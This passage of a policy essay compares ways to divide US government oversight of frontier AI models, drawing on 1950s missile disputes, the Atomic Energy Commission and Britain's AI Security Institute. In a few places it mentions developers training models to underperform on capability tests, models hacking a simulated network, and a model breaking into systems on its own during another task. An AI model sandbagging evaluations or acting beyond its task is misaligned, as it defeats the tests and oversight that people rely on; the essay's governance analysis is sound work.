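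Officials then told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the investment site Value the Markets, attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If that is right, his office could direct part of another department's work even though the order gives it only an advisory role.

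CAISI has continued its public work since the pause began. It has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June for anyone to download, and issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. A draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI and uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". CAISI seems to have kept its work on standards and foreign models, but the public learns less about its reviews of unreleased American models.

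### The argument over a civilian or an intelligence agency

OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency, and that CAISI should have a more central role. One of their reasons is that CAISI already evaluates models. It has agreements with the main developers, and its mandate covers biology as well as hacking. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument in May, before Trump signed the order. It wrote that developers could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release without a new law. It also warned that future administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a political tool.

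The main argument for the NSA is its expertise. The agency has some of the government's best technical specialists in cybersecurity, and its director is already responsible for the security of classified and military networks. A useful test of a model's hacking ability may also draw on secret knowledge of how attackers break into such networks. Just Security, a law and policy publication, calls the NSA-led benchmark worthwhile but objects mainly that the process is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part. Senator Mark Warner has proposed mandatory NSA review, according to Faegre Drinker.

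Some support for using security agencies came before the order and covered more than hacking. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also uncertain, Kratsios suggested that the Energy Department, the defence department and the intelligence agencies could evaluate whether AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Energy Department is a civilian agency with classified laboratories, so choosing it would avoid part of the dispute.

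The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because its director commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to American networks but could also help Cyber Command break into foreign ones, so the person judging the model's danger would have a reason to want to use it. This is an inference from the director's two jobs, and no one has shown that it has affected a decision. CAISI has no comparable operational use for such a model, which makes it easier for companies and the public to trust its results.

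The pause on CAISI's reports suggests that the White House can restrict what a civilian agency publishes as well as what an intelligence agency does, which weakens the argument that a civilian agency would be more open. A standards institute does have more practice at publishing its methods, but moving the work back to Commerce would probably make little difference to openness without a rule on publication.

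The NSA's expertise seems a good reason to involve it heavily in overseeing hacking risks, but it is a poor reason to give the agency oversight of every risk. Frontier models are general-purpose, and an expert in network intrusion may know nothing about viruses that infect people. The TRAINS Taskforce had already shown one way to use defence specialists without putting their department in charge. The NSA's AI Security Center also reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, so the dispute is partly about who should lead, set the threshold and decide what the public may learn.

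### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework might settle some of what the order left open, including which agency receives a model. The order set a deadline of 1 August, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying the framework was "complete by the deadline". On 4 August the White House went over it with companies in staff-level meetings. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order doesn't require publication. It makes the benchmarking process classified but contains no similar instruction for the framework.

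The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the program works. The distinction seems sound, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape designation, but would gain no such advantage from knowing which office receives the model.

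In a joint letter, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for publication, according to Semafor. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders cannot learn the evaluation criteria or who the trusted partners are. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

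On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The government produced 132 pages later that month, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed very little. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office withheld everything it had found in response to a narrowed request, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

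The office had to supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes. The framework is seven pages long and dates from 31 July. Another record is a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle.

The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, and one of the messages is a letter from Commerce. Both offices therefore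 seem to have helped run the process, although this part of the order gives them only consulting roles.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework include national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of privileged communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argues that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. The government also called the framework complete and went over it with companies, which makes it awkward to treat the document as part of internal deliberations, but that objection doesn't address the national security claim. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of early November.

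Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A model is closed if its developer keeps the underlying files and lets people use it only as a service. The sources told Axios that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The executive order describes the threshold only in terms of cyber capabilities, so the framework's wording may be broader, but this is hard to confirm without the full text.

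The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering including them. For Chinese open models, officials have considered tools held by other parts of the government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists trade restrictions from Commerce and a warning from the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office against using the models. A closed American model might therefore go to the government for testing before release, while an open Chinese model with the same hacking ability would reach CAISI only after anyone could download it.

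## What the dividing line measures: missile range and its possible counterparts in AI

The framework leaves out open models, so whether a model is open helps decide which agency sees it and when. A dividing line is a property that decides which agency a system or task belongs to. For surface-to-surface missiles, Wilson used range as the dividing line and derived the 200-mile limit from the depth of the battlefield.

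Range is a physical quantity, so even rival services could measure it and agree on the result. Designers largely fixed it when they chose the engine, fuel load and warhead weight, so officials could tell years before the missile flew which service would own it. A test flight could then confirm the figure. Changing a finished missile's range by much usually meant rebuilding it, which took time and money and was hard to hide.

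Range was also somewhat related to a missile's purpose. A commander supporting infantry seldom needs to hit anything 1,000 miles away, and a missile that flies 60 miles is little use against steelworks on another continent. Missiles on either side of the limit therefore tended to do different jobs, and the government already had a service for each job. A measure unrelated to purpose could be just as precise without helping the government decide which service should own a missile.

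### Where range stopped helping

A missile's range was only a loose guide to its use, because range sets only the maximum distance to a target. A missile that can fly 400 miles can also hit a target 150 miles away, so the Army could reasonably want one for its own battles. The same rocket also flies farther with a lighter warhead.

The 200-mile limit lasted about two years. According to Lethbridge's *Pershing I Fact Sheet*, the government rescinded it in 1958, and the Army went ahead with the Pershing missile, which it hoped would fly up to 800 miles. Pershing's actual range was 460 miles, more than twice the old limit. Range was as easy to measure in 1958 as in 1956, but that did not stop the government from dropping the limit when it wanted a different policy.

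For air defence, Wilson divided area defence from point defence, even though he admitted that nobody could define them precisely. His memorandum, which Wolf reprints, mentions "an arbitrary range limitation" as an alternative. He didn't explain his choice, but range would probably have been a poor guide, since both services would be firing missiles at the same bombers, often on their way to the same cities.

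Wilson made up for the vagueness partly by naming the missiles in each category. This settled who owned Nike and Bomarc but not who would own their successors. He also barred the services from planning new missile sites on their own. The commander responsible for continental air defence had to recommend each site, and the Joint Chiefs had to approve it.

The same memorandum limited Army aircraft by another physical measure, empty weight. Aeroplanes could weigh no more than 5,000 pounds and helicopters no more than 20,000. Wilson could grant exceptions, and he mentioned that he had just let the Army buy five de Havilland transport planes for testing.

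He also barred Army aircraft from certain tasks, including close air support, which means attacking enemy forces near friendly troops. Wolf writes that by the mid-1970s the Army's helicopters nevertheless supplied much of the close air support it needed. Army doctrine distinguished this "organic" support from the centralized kind that the Air Force provided. The list of tasks matched the government's concerns more closely than the weight limit did, but the Army could get around it by describing the task differently. Choosing a dividing line for AI involves a similar trade-off, because the properties that are easiest to measure tend to be the least useful for predicting what a model will do.

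### One model and three results

Three results published between 23 November and 1 December 2026 make OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a useful test case.

One concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

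Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced each of ten household and light industrial tasks five times, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, against 43 for the next best model. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model could reliably load a dishwasher.

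The third result is in mathematics. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song in 2026, solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", meaning GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified and simplified the work.

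The table applies five possible dividing lines to these results. The assignments are inferences from what American agencies already do. Two of the agencies have not been mentioned so far: the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which deals with dangerous household goods, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which deals with dangerous workplaces.

| Dividing line | Network intrusion | Humanoid robot | Spanning-tree algorithm |
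|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One agency for all large models, perhaps CAISI | The same agency | The same agency |
| Measured capability | NSA, if the model passes a cyber threshold | Nobody, unless an agency sets a robotics threshold | Nobody, unless an agency sets a research threshold |
| Sector of use | The victim's regulator, such as Treasury for a bank | CPSC in homes, OSHA in factories | Nobody |
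| Stage | NSA before release, CISA and the FBI afterwards | CPSC and OSHA, after release | Nobody, after release |
| Type of threat | NSA and CISA | Nobody, unless the robot escapes human control | Nobody |

### Training compute

Training compute, the total arithmetic a developer uses to train a model, is the nearest equivalent to range. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long.

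Several laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A leading model of late 2026 such as GPT-6.2 Astra very probably exceeds all three thresholds.

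These laws use compute to decide which models and developers have extra duties. Compute suits that purpose fairly well, but it is much less useful for choosing between agencies. A longer-range missile generally had a different job from a shorter-range one, whereas a model with more training compute tends to be better at hacking, and at controlling robots and mathematics as well. If the government gave models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to Commerce and the rest to the NSA, both agencies would need experts on every subject, and each would see only some of the models.

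Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's researchers had earlier estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the compute after about 27 months, which would put the new model below the American thresholds.

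Models can gain some of their ability after training, without adding to the total compute used to train them. Khanna and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings, which make it work longer on a problem. In the robot test, models could improve through practice and note-taking.

A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could therefore train a model to just below it and use more computing power when people run the model. It could also distil a smaller model from a larger one. SB 53 closes one route by counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. An agency might also abuse the measure, by arguing for a lower threshold that would give it more models to oversee and a bigger budget. To keep the threshold from becoming outdated, the European law lets the Commission change it and designate models below it, which adds some judgement to a measure that was attractive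 mainly because it needed none.

### Measured capability

The government could instead divide models by what they can do in tests, as the executive order does with its classified cyber benchmark. Companies apply similar thresholds to their own models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

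Capability is much closer than compute to what worries governments, but a model's measured capability depends heavily on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, or 38 percent. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100 percent on another hacking test, ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from software flaws found in the previous three months.

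The scores don't contradict each other, since the tests differ in difficulty. But if the government put the NSA in charge of overseeing every model that scored above 50 percent, the choice of test would decide whether the NSA oversaw this one. An agency that wanted to oversee more models could favour an easy test, while a developer that wanted to avoid review would prefer a hard one. A developer might also train its model to underperform.

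The equipment around a model also affects the result. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT Astra a memory of its surroundings and a set of ready-made movements, and it used a physical humanoid to tidy a real kitchen it had never seen. An agency could correctly find that a model was bad at controlling robots, and that finding could be out of date a month later because someone had written better connecting software.

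This line probably goes out of date fastest of the five. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time in a simulated attack on a much better defended network. The institute had expected the harder test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A law that named a particular test might need revising every year. A verbal definition like OpenAI's would last longer, but someone would have to decide which systems count as well defended.

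### Sector of use

Dividing by sector would leave most work with the regulators that already have it. The CPSC would deal with a household robot whether a language model or older software controlled it. This line would probably go out of date most slowly, because homes, banks and hospitals change much more slowly than models do. But every regulator would need people who understand AI.

The boundaries between sectors can still cause disputes. In the HomeBody demonstrations, the robot threw away spoiled milk and fetched someone's medicine. It looks like a household appliance in both cases. If a company sold the same robot to help patients manage their treatment, the Food and Drug Administration might be able to regulate it as a medical device, because the agency's authority depends largely on intended use. The company could therefore use its advertising to influence which regulator it faced,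 much as the Army kept its helicopters useful by calling their work organic support. A regulator could also define its sector more broadly, as the Army did with the battlefield.

Dividing oversight by sector works poorly for deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company isn't working in any regulated sector. The victim usually is, so the Treasury might take the case if the company were a bank, but only after the break-in. A regulator can make banks strengthen their defenses in advance, but it has no obvious authority over the developer of the model the criminal used.

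The division assigns the spanning-tree algorithm to no agency, which seems right. No agency reviews algorithms that human mathematicians discover, and this one has little obvious potential for harm. The best earlier method was already very nearly as fast. Leaving some activities unassigned doesn't mean that a division of oversight has failed.

### Stage

The executive order already divides its work largely by stage, so this line is partly in place. During training, the government's main task is to help developers prevent theft. The NSA has the most influence before release. After release, CISA, the Treasury's clearinghouse, and the FBI do most of the work, with the FBI investigating intrusions.

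Agencies that oversee a model before and after its release may in effect be looking at different products. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, states that its results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra, with those safeguards, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. An agency that tests the model before release might therefore reasonably call it dangerous, while an agency that monitors ordinary customers' use finds little wrong.

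Some abilities may appear only after release. HomeBody's developers made Astra useful in a kitchen by adding new software around it, without training it further. A reviewer who had approved the model weeks earlier would have had no particular reason to test it with that software. If the reviewer's responsibility ended at release, what they had learned about the model might also go unused when the robot caused an accident.

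A developer can exploit the line by deciding what counts as a release. It could use a powerful model internally for months, offer it to a few customers as a preview, or describe a substantially better version as an update. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra together, and it isn't obvious from the names whether the second should have had its own full review. The reviewing agency could also exploit the line by attaching conditions to a release that let it supervise the model long afterwards. The stages should remain recognizable for years, but frequent updates make it harder to say which one a model is in.

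### Type of threat

Under this line, the NSA and CISA would handle hacking, biological specialists would handle the risk that models help people make dangerous viruses, and some other body would handle loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The main advantage is that each threat would go to the people who understand it.

Horizon attributes the current choice of lead agencies to frontier models' effect on cybersecurity. It notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a comparable shock in biology soon, though many people are sceptical. Offices that deal with biological incidents would then have a larger role. The government could assign that role in advance, and a division based on categories of threat would probably last much longer than one based on any test score. But the most serious threat in a few years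 may be one that nobody has listed.

A greater difficulty is that developers don't necessarily build dangerous abilities separately. According to gentic.news, the AI Security Institute has warned that hacking skill is emerging from general improvements in AI. A developer who improves a model's mathematical reasoning might also make it better at hacking. The NSA therefore cannot confine itself to models built for hacking, and an agency overseeing biological risks would have much the same problem.

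The threats also overlap. An intrusion is an ordinary cyber matter if a person told the model to break in, but it may be a case of lost control if the model broke in on its own while doing another task. Investigators might need weeks to find out which had happened, and in the meantime two agencies could each have a good claim to the case. An agency that wanted more work could define its threat broadly. The NSA, for example, could plausibly argue that any model able to operate computers unsupervised is a cyber risk. A developer could exploit a narrow definition by testing only for the harms it lists.

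Ordinary accidents fall outside all three categories. One robot task in the Artificial Analysis test was to pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper. If a robot scalded someone while doing this at home, the accident would involve neither hacking nor biology, and the owner might well be able to switch the robot off. The CPSC would still have to deal with the accident, so a division by threat would also need the sector regulators.

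### Does generality make division impossible?

A sceptic could argue that these difficulties all arise because frontier AI is too general to divide, and that any division must therefore fail. A missile had a limited set of jobs, so the government could match it to a service, while a frontier model can hack, run a robot and help with mathematics. A line such as compute puts one agency in charge of all these uses, and the other lines can put several agencies in charge of the same model.

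Wilson often divided the uses of a machine between the services, whereas the argument assumes that the government has to divide the machines themselves. He told the Army to use existing Navy, Air Force or civilian aircraft where they suited its needs, so more than one service could fly the same type of aeroplane. He then specified what the Army could use its aircraft for, such as carrying messages or evacuating the wounded. Talos, an air-defence missile, belonged to the Navy on ships and to the Army on land. Rockets were fairly general-purpose too, and with extra stages the Army's Redstone missile put a satellite into orbit.

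The same approach works for many uses of AI. A bank supervisor can set rules for lending decisions without any authority over GPT-6.2 Astra, and the CPSC can act against a dangerous robot without knowing how much compute was used to train the model that controls it. Neither agency needs jurisdiction over the model, so agencies can still divide some of the oversight even though one model has many uses.

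Uses of an AI model are harder to tell apart than uses of a missile. Anyone could see whether a Talos launcher stood on a ship or in a field. A company running Astra on its servers can serve a bank, a mathematician and a criminal in the same minute, and usually only that company and its customers can see who is using it for what. If agencies divide oversight by use, they therefore depend heavily on the developer's records and monitoring, which Wilson did not need to divide missiles.

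Dividing a model's uses between agencies also doesn't help with decisions about the whole model, such as whether to release it, delay it or protect it from theft. If the NSA had persuaded OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.2 Astra because of its hacking ability, Khanna and colleagues would have lost its help with their work on spanning trees, which raises no security concerns. An agency responsible only for cyber risks has little reason to consider that loss, and a science agency may know too little about hacking to judge whether the loss is justified.

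How much this matters depends on whether safeguards can separate the uses of a single model. If Astra reliably refused to hack for anyone without permission, OpenAI could release it for mathematics and let only approved security firms use its hacking skills. Different agencies could then oversee the two versions almost as if they were separate products. OpenAI's 91.5 percent refusal rate suggests that the separation is only partial. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are probably not independent and OpenAI's monitoring might catch a persistent user.

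Open models are a harder case because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and no company can refuse that person's requests. The decision to publish an open model therefore has to cover all its uses at once.

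## Separating development, testing and use

A decision about a whole model still involves several jobs, which different agencies can do. In the missile settlement, one service could develop a weapon and test it on another's range, and a third could end up using it. The usual summary, in which the Air Force got the long-range missiles and the Army the short-range ones, leaves out this division of work.

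### Developing a weapon did not decide who used it

In the November 1949 memorandum that set out the replacement test, the Joint Chiefs also asked Johnson to issue a general policy on new weapons. Under the policy, as Wolf reprints it, any service could use a new weapon that it needed for its assigned functions, whichever service had developed it. Each service would initially judge its own needs, but if functions conflicted or money was short, the Chiefs would decide according to what the weapon could contribute to the whole war effort. The developing service also had to invite any other service with "an operational interest" in the weapon to participate. The Chiefs did not change this policy when they revised their missile assignments in March 1950.

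The policy gave services less reason to start a program just to avoid being left without a weapon. They were also less able to claim a task by developing a weapon for it, though the practice continued.

Wilson repeated the principle in 1956, writing that a department's development of a weapon "does not in itself predetermine its use". He reserved the decision on use for the Secretary of Defense, who would first hear from the Chiefs and the service secretaries. He also separated development from funding. For fiscal year 1958, the Air Force had to fund land-based IRBMs as needed, although the Army was developing one of them, Jupiter. The Army had to fund the land-based version of the Navy's Talos. A service that must pay for a weapon it will use has a reason to ask whether it is worth the money. But the Air Force had its own IRBM, Thor, so it had little reason to fund Jupiter generously.

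Private companies develop frontier models, so no agency can claim one on the grounds that it built it. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* as a major buyer of AI that others designed and that it could not reproduce and would struggle to give up. An agency might still claim a model because it tested the model first, but the 1949 policy suggests that testing shouldn't give it that right. The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, has a similar rule for AI that national security agencies customize or build themselves. They are to share it with one another "to support multiple missions where possible".

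### The three proving grounds

Flight testing a missile requires a large empty area, and radars and cameras to track it. Neufeld recounts that in April 1946 the heads of the War and Navy departments jointly endorsed a national missile program with shared procurement, testing and training. The services kept fighting over development, but in front of Harold Stuart's board in early 1950 they agreed on only two matters, one of which was test ranges.

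The Chiefs accepted that the country needed three ranges, and gave one to each service. The Army got White Sands in New Mexico, which would absorb the neighbouring Holloman Air Force Base. The Navy got Point Mugu in California, and the Air Force got Banana River in Florida. The host service commanded, ran and paid for its range, but had to let the other two use it for suitable flight tests. If a missile needed special instruments, the department responsible for that missile bought them.

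The Chiefs withdrew their earlier recommendation of a joint command for Banana River. The paper gives no reason, but a single department running a range is easier to hold responsible for safety and spending. To protect the other departments using a range, an interdepartmental group would write common policies for running the ranges. But each department issued those policies itself, so the one running a range could probably still have given its own missiles the best dates.

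All three sites are still in use. The Army runs White Sands, where other services, universities, companies and foreign militaries also test equipment. The Navy is still at Point Mugu, and the Space Force now runs the Florida range, which launches NASA and military rockets. The practice of one host and many users has lasted more than 75 years, compared with about two for Wilson's 200-mile limit.

### Four jobs in overseeing a model

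Overseeing a frontier model involves at least four jobs. Somebody has to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Somebody has to set the threshold at which the results call for special treatment. Somebody may have to restrict the release, by delaying it or limiting who gets the model. Some agencies will also want to use the model themselves.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model breaks into a test network in nine attempts out of ten. Measuring this takes technical skill. Deciding whether that rate is too high for an ordinary release is a different kind of judgement, because it depends on how well defended real networks are and what the public would lose by waiting. Restricting the release then requires legal authority or the developer's consent. A military command might want the same model because it succeeds so often.

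The NSA currently has a part in at least three of these jobs. It helps build the cyber benchmark, its director determines which models the order covers, and it uses AI in its own work. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the designation. In the same article, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

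The order gives nobody the job of restricting a release, but the NSA may be doing some of it informally. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) describes an effort by the agency, connected with fears about encryption, that was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". If the NSA is persuading companies to hold models back, it has a role in all four jobs, and those companies have no obvious place to appeal.

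### When one agency holds several jobs

The table lists what could go wrong when one body does two of the jobs. The temptations and remedies are inferences, and nobody has shown that an agency has acted on any of them.

| Jobs combined | Possible temptation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and threshold | Adjust the threshold after seeing a model's results | Fix the threshold before testing |
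| Evaluation and use | Keep the test copy for operations | Require deletion, with outside checks |
| Threshold and use | Set the threshold low to see more models early | Let another body set it |
| Threshold and restriction | Set the threshold low to gain power over more developers | Let developers appeal elsewhere |
| Restriction and use | Delay the public release while using the model | Limit how long a delay can last |

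The combination of judging and using models matters most at the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the NSA's ambition in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, published in August, when the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing program. An agency might want such access for testing, operations or both. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center, which works on evaluations, also supplies expertise to a study of how to run commercial models on the most highly classified systems. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies are supposed to get the most advanced models "without delay".

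This could bias the NSA's judgement in either direction. The agency might designate too many models, because a designation can lead to up to 30 days of early access. It might also be too lenient with a company whose model it had come to depend on. Since the benchmark is classified, outsiders would struggle to detect either bias. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the classified benchmark as an accountability problem for similar reasons.

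Companies also have conflicts of interest here. Under NSPM-11, agencies, including the defence department, must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Declining to share a model isn't clearly such an act, but a firm that hopes for defence contracts may be reluctant to take the risk.

There is a reasonable case for letting users test models. People who break into networks for a living know which laboratory results would matter on a real one, and an agency that works with a model every day will notice failures that a short evaluation misses. Wilson also let the Army do its own "user testing" of aircraft, though he told it to rely on Air Force and Navy research facilities. The missile precedent separated development from use but never required a neutral tester, so the case for keeping the NSA's users out of its evaluations has to rest on other evidence.

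### The Atomic Energy Commission

Some of that evidence comes from nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 it passed a law that made commercial reactors possible. The law gave the commission three tasks: continuing to make nuclear weapons, promoting the private use of atomic energy and protecting the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, describes these tasks in a history as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

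The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. These jobs were hard to separate, partly because the people who best understood how reactors could fail were often the people developing them. They were also incompatible, because a strict safety rule could slow the industry that the AEC was supposed to build up. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect public safety without imposing requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth.

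The AEC separated its regulatory staff from the rest of its organization in the early 1960s, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. During that decade, a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it.

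According to *Atomic Fission*, Wellock and Boyle's (2025) history of the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission, President Ford signed the law dividing the agency on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

This is good evidence that combining the jobs can destroy confidence in a regulator, even among people who favour the technology, but weaker evidence that it made reactors less safe. Much of the account comes from the NRC, which the split created. Congress also had another motive, as the Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted to consolidate the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research as well as improve nuclear regulation.

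The NSA is only partly comparable to the AEC, because it has no duty to promote AI companies. It is closer to the AEC's weapons program, which used the technology the commission regulated. A conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it is more likely in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and exists largely to help American business. Moving evaluations from the NSA to CAISI would therefore exchange one conflict of interest for another. The AEC tried and failed to separate its functions internally, which is relevant to both agencies. For example, an NSA director who promised to keep testers apart from operators would still be in charge of both.

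The breakup gave the national laboratories to the research agency rather than to the regulator, the NRC, which has since paid them for some of its safety research. A regulator can apparently be independent while using facilities that belong to another agency.

### A tester without regulatory power

Britain has gone further than the United States in separating the jobs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute was to test for misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards and loss of control.

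Developers risk less by sharing a model with the institute because it cannot block the model, and the institute has no stake in where a legal threshold falls. According to its founding paper, only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests need "very sensitive knowledge". Britain gave that work to the institute, which is part of a civilian ministry, so testers can have access to secrets without an intelligence agency being in charge.

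By most accounts the institute does its job well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and count similar organizations in ten other countries. They also warn that the institute's access to unreleased models has been under threat. It cannot compel companies to share anything, so it has its own conflict of interest, since a company might respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds that the institute's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, who bring needed skills but may know the people whose work they are testing.

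No one is required to act on the institute's findings either. It could publish the Zero Energy result, but it had no power to limit who used GPT-6.2 Astra. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions on release and intervene when harm appears. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a "power to stop" as separate gaps.

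The right to test models and the power to stop a release are worth keeping separate. Parliament could give the first to the institute and the second to another body. The institute would then depend less on companies' goodwill without having to defend release decisions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law.

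### Could agencies share a test facility?

The proving grounds are probably the part of the missile settlement that transfers best to AI. A service could use a range whether or not it had won the argument over who should own a missile, so the ranges worked without an agreed dividing line. In an AI equivalent, one host would run secure computers and keep trained staff. The NSA could bring tests of whether a model can hack, biologists could bring tests of whether it can help someone make a virus, and each agency would use the results in its own field. This would leave open whether the country should duplicate the facility with a second, independent one.

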